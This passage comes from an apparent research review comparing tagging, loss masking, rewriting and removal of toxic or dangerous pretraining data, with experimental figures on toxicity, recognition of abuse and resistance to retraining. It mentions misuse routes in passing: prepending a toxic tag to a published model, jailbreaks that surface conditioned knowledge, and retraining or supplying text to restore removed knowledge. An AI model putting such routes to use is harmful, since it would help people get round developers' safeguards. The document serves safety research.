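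A model trained with tags can still write the insult from the earlier example when given the toxic tag. It writes the insult 0.21% of the time after the clean tag, 50% after the toxic tag and possibly 2.2% with no tag. If the toxic segments are masked instead, the model learns only from the clean ones, so it writes the insult 0.21% of the time without needing a tag, and there is no toxic tag to misuse.

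#### The OLMo experiment

Wang and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo 1B near the end of its pretraining, rather than pretraining a model from scratch. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training, replacing about 5% with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's corpus. Because of that filter, OLMo had been trained on little abusive text before the experiment.

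A classifier scored each Reddit sentence from 0 to 1. About 34 million tokens were in sentences above 0.99, 81 million in sentences between 0.0001 and 0.99, and 97 million in sentences below 0.0001. The masked version excluded the loss on the first two groups. The penalised version applied the penalty only above 0.99, because penalising the middle group slightly damaged the model. This makes sense, because when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, the masked version loses one training example, while the penalised version is trained to avoid harmless words.

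For comparison, the researchers trained one model normally on all the Reddit text and another on only its harmless sentences. They also tested the original OLMo. They measured toxic generation by having each model write its most likely continuation of 2,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts. They measured recognition by training a linear probe on each model's internal activations to pick out toxic online comments.

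Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the model trained normally on the same Reddit text, and their output was much less toxic. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognition. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the benefit seems to come from the toxic text rather than from the additional Reddit data.

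The advantage survived instruction tuning on 150,000 examples. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model got better at recognizing abuse as the amount of abuse grew. Its output also became more toxic, but much more slowly than a normally trained model's. This small rise could come from abuse the classifier missed, or from the model learning to imitate what it reads.

Masking did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions of harmless text. Perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.1 for the model trained with masking and 17.2 for the model trained on only the harmless sentences. The penalty raised perplexity to 17.9, apparently because the model learned to avoid Reddit's style along with the abuse.

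A second experiment tested the same separation with facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on descriptions of invented authors and masked the authors' names. When asked about these authors, the model used a name in 4.1% of answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2%. The model therefore learned facts about people it rarely named, though fewer than with ordinary fine-tuning.

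SLUNG comes closer than tagging to what developers want from toxic text, but the evidence is limited. The researchers did not train a tagged model for comparison or test the models with jailbreaks. They also looked only at the most likely continuation, which is a much easier test to pass than looking at the worst of 25.

Tagging preserves a model's ability to write abuse on request, while masking does not. A developer might want this ability for writing a villain's dialogue or generating training examples for a moderation classifier.

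### Rewriting the text

Rewriting replaces abusive text with a polite version before training. The second sentence of the Mill Street post might become "Whoever planned this should have allowed less time". This keeps the complaint but leaves the insult out of the training data.

Shao and colleagues describe such a method in *Detoxification for LLM*. The rewriting works as follows:

1. The language model Qwen2.5-3B gets the toxic text with an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity.
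2. A smaller model, fine-tuned on hate speech, predicts each next word alongside it. The method lowers the scores of words that the hate-speech model considers likelier than Qwen does.
3. The method produces several drafts with different amounts of randomness and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

In step 2, the strength of the correction depends on the distance δ between the two models' predictions:

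new score = Qwen's score − α × |hate-speech model's score|, where α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If δ is 0.5, α is about 0.29. A word with a score of 8 from Qwen and 10 from the hate-speech model drops to 5.1, which makes it about 18 times less likely relative to words whose scores don't change. When the two models' predictions are nearly the same, the correction is close to zero.

In step 3, toxicity and similarity count equally. A draft with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.89, so it beats a draft with a toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.85.

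The researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four finished models on the result. They used Detoxify to measure toxicity probability on ToxiGen. The table shows each model before and after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how fluent the model's output is, and lower is better. Variety is the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the output. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

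| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Variety | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.46 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.45 → 0.26 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell sharply in every model. The paper's abstract reports a smaller reduction for GPT2-XL, from 0.42 to 0.18, because it compares the method with the best earlier ones rather than with the unmodified model. Toxicity also fell on prompts about disability, a subject the researchers had left out of the hate speech they rewrote. On those prompts, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

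Most of the effect comes from the correction in step 2, and asking a small model to rewrite text politely is not enough to produce a clean corpus. In a separate comparison on GPT2-XL, fine-tuning on text that Qwen had rewritten from the instruction alone reduced toxicity probability only to 0.48. Adding the correction lowered it to 0.26. Choosing the best of three drafts then raised it slightly, to 0.28, but kept the text closer to the original.

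Rewriting also made the models' output blander. Variety fell by roughly half in most of the models, and perplexity more than doubled in two. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can lose sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone, and can make a model's output sound like a template. In a novel or a court transcript, those qualities may be most of what made the text worth keeping. The researchers measured quality automatically, without a systematic human evaluation. They also used Detoxify both to select the drafts and to score the finished models, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

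These experiments involved fine-tuning existing models, so they don't show what rewriting would do throughout pretraining. Maini and colleagues did make their models safer by pretraining them on rewritten text, but that text also explained what was harmful about the original, which might help a model recognise harm. Shao and colleagues did not test whether their models could recognise harm, and a polite paraphrase contains little that could teach a model to do so.

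Rewriting also takes more compute than adding a tag. Suppose a developer trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and rewrites the 4% that are toxic, generating three drafts of each passage. If this is done with a 3-billion-parameter model and a 0.5-billion-parameter hate-speech model, it would take about 5% as many operations as the training. The share of GPU time would be larger, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does.

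### The case for removal

If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with toxicity tags, anyone can easily make it abusive by putting the toxic tag in front of a prompt. Deleting the tag before release is not a reliable defence. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, argue more generally that conditional training still teaches a model harmful knowledge, which jailbreaks may bring out. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to control tokens. Removing the toxic text leaves less for a jailbreak to bring out, although a determined user can still retrain the model to be abusive.

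*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that removal can withstand retraining. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. One filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. Another used a classifier to recheck some of these documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

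The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning it throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

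Filtering did not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models answered questions well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

The researchers also tried replacing the removed knowledge with false information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the subject to include errors, then mixed these into the last phase of pretraining. This was no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the subject. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

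Filters can also have a much smaller effect. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of one third of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly. They did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

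#### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter can be more precise if it removes single words and phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and another left them readable but masked their loss, as in masked SLUNG.

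For the largest models, the placeholder version predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the predictions were as bad as those of an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. The models lost little of their non-medical knowledge.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much training on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model. They compared these amounts with the training needed to undo an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's representation of medicine. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many. Masking is therefore much less resistant to retraining than the placeholder version, presumably because the model still reads the masked words and learns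 to represent them. This is the best available evidence about how well a model trained with SLUNG would withstand retraining, although it concerns medicine rather than toxic text.

A little further training can undo even removal. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. Training the model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to bring its loss on such papers back to that of an unfiltered model. After token filtering, this took 230,000 tokens. They then combined document filtering with regularly added training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, an idea similar to SLUNG's penalty. This raised the number to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used for pretraining.

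These figures come from a test that measures something different from the one behind the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which look much better for removal. A model can probably predict medical papers much better once it has picked up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, which take longer to learn.

#### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

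A model without medical knowledge may still get medical questions, so its developer needs to control how it responds. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often than before. The model trained with masked loss refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

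Document filtering worked badly here. The model trained on the filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to distinguish the two.

The researchers suggest that a filtered model can recognise the removed subject by its unfamiliar words, which would let it refuse medical questions without understanding them. In support of this, the filtered models could still identify medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. It would therefore be harder for a developer to make such a model refuse only some medical questions.

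### Why abuse is different from technical knowledge

Rathi and Radford's success with refusals doesn't contradict the finding that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxic text. A filtered model can separate medicine from other subjects, in effect, by whether the words are new to it. This won't work for abuse, because insults use familiar words. "Brainless" and "idiot" both appear in harmless novels and news reports, so a filtered model will have encountered them many times. Rathi and Radford also point out this difference between medicine and abuse.

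A filtered model would probably also relearn abuse more easily than how to grow a virus, which takes many specific facts that it would have to learn one by one. It already knows the common words that insults use, so a few examples may be enough to teach it the hostile tone. None of the papers on resistance to retraining tested this with abuse.

The prompt alone can also supply the tone, much as an abstract supplied the missing facts in *Deep Ignorance*. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter made the model less likely to write abuse, but the model still wrote some in response to 41% of toxic prompts.

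Resistance to retraining also matters less for abuse than for weapon instructions. People may depend on a model for those instructions, but they can write an insult themselves or use another model. The main exception is large-scale harassment, where a model saves a lot of work. Most developers are more concerned about the model writing abuse for people who never asked for it.

Masking seems better than tagging when the aim is a model that recognises abuse without writing it, because a masked model doesn't depend on anyone supplying a clean tag. In the only direct test, a masked model also recognised abuse better than a model trained normally on the same text. Removal is safer for dangerous technical knowledge, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights.

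### The four approaches side by side

No experiment has compared all four approaches on the same corpus, so the table combines results from models that differ in size, training data and tests.

| | Tagging | Removing | Masking the loss | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | All the text, with labels | Only the text that passes the filter | All the text | The toxic text in a polite version |
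| What it learns to produce | All the text, with abuse mostly under the toxic tag | The text that passes the filter | The harmless text, including what follows abuse | The polite version and the harmless text |
| Default output | Slightly less toxic than after standard pretraining | Less toxic, and more so with a stricter filter | Much less toxic than after normal training on the same text | Much less toxic after fine-tuning on rewritten text. No direct evidence for pretraining | 
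| Recognition of abuse | About as good as with a mild filter that replaces the toxic text | Usually worse, especially on hard cases | Better than after normal training on the same text | No direct evidence |
| Tamper resistance | Harm tags helped against benign fine-tuning, possibly because of SafeBeam. No direct evidence for deliberate retraining | Strong for facts about dangerous biology. No direct evidence for abuse | Weaker than removing tokens, for medical text. No direct evidence for abuse | Helped against benign fine-tuning. No direct evidence for deliberate retraining |
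| Cost | Scoring the corpus, and supplying the clean tag with every request | Scoring the corpus, and losing or replacing text | Scoring each sentence or token | Scoring the corpus, generating new text, and blander output |
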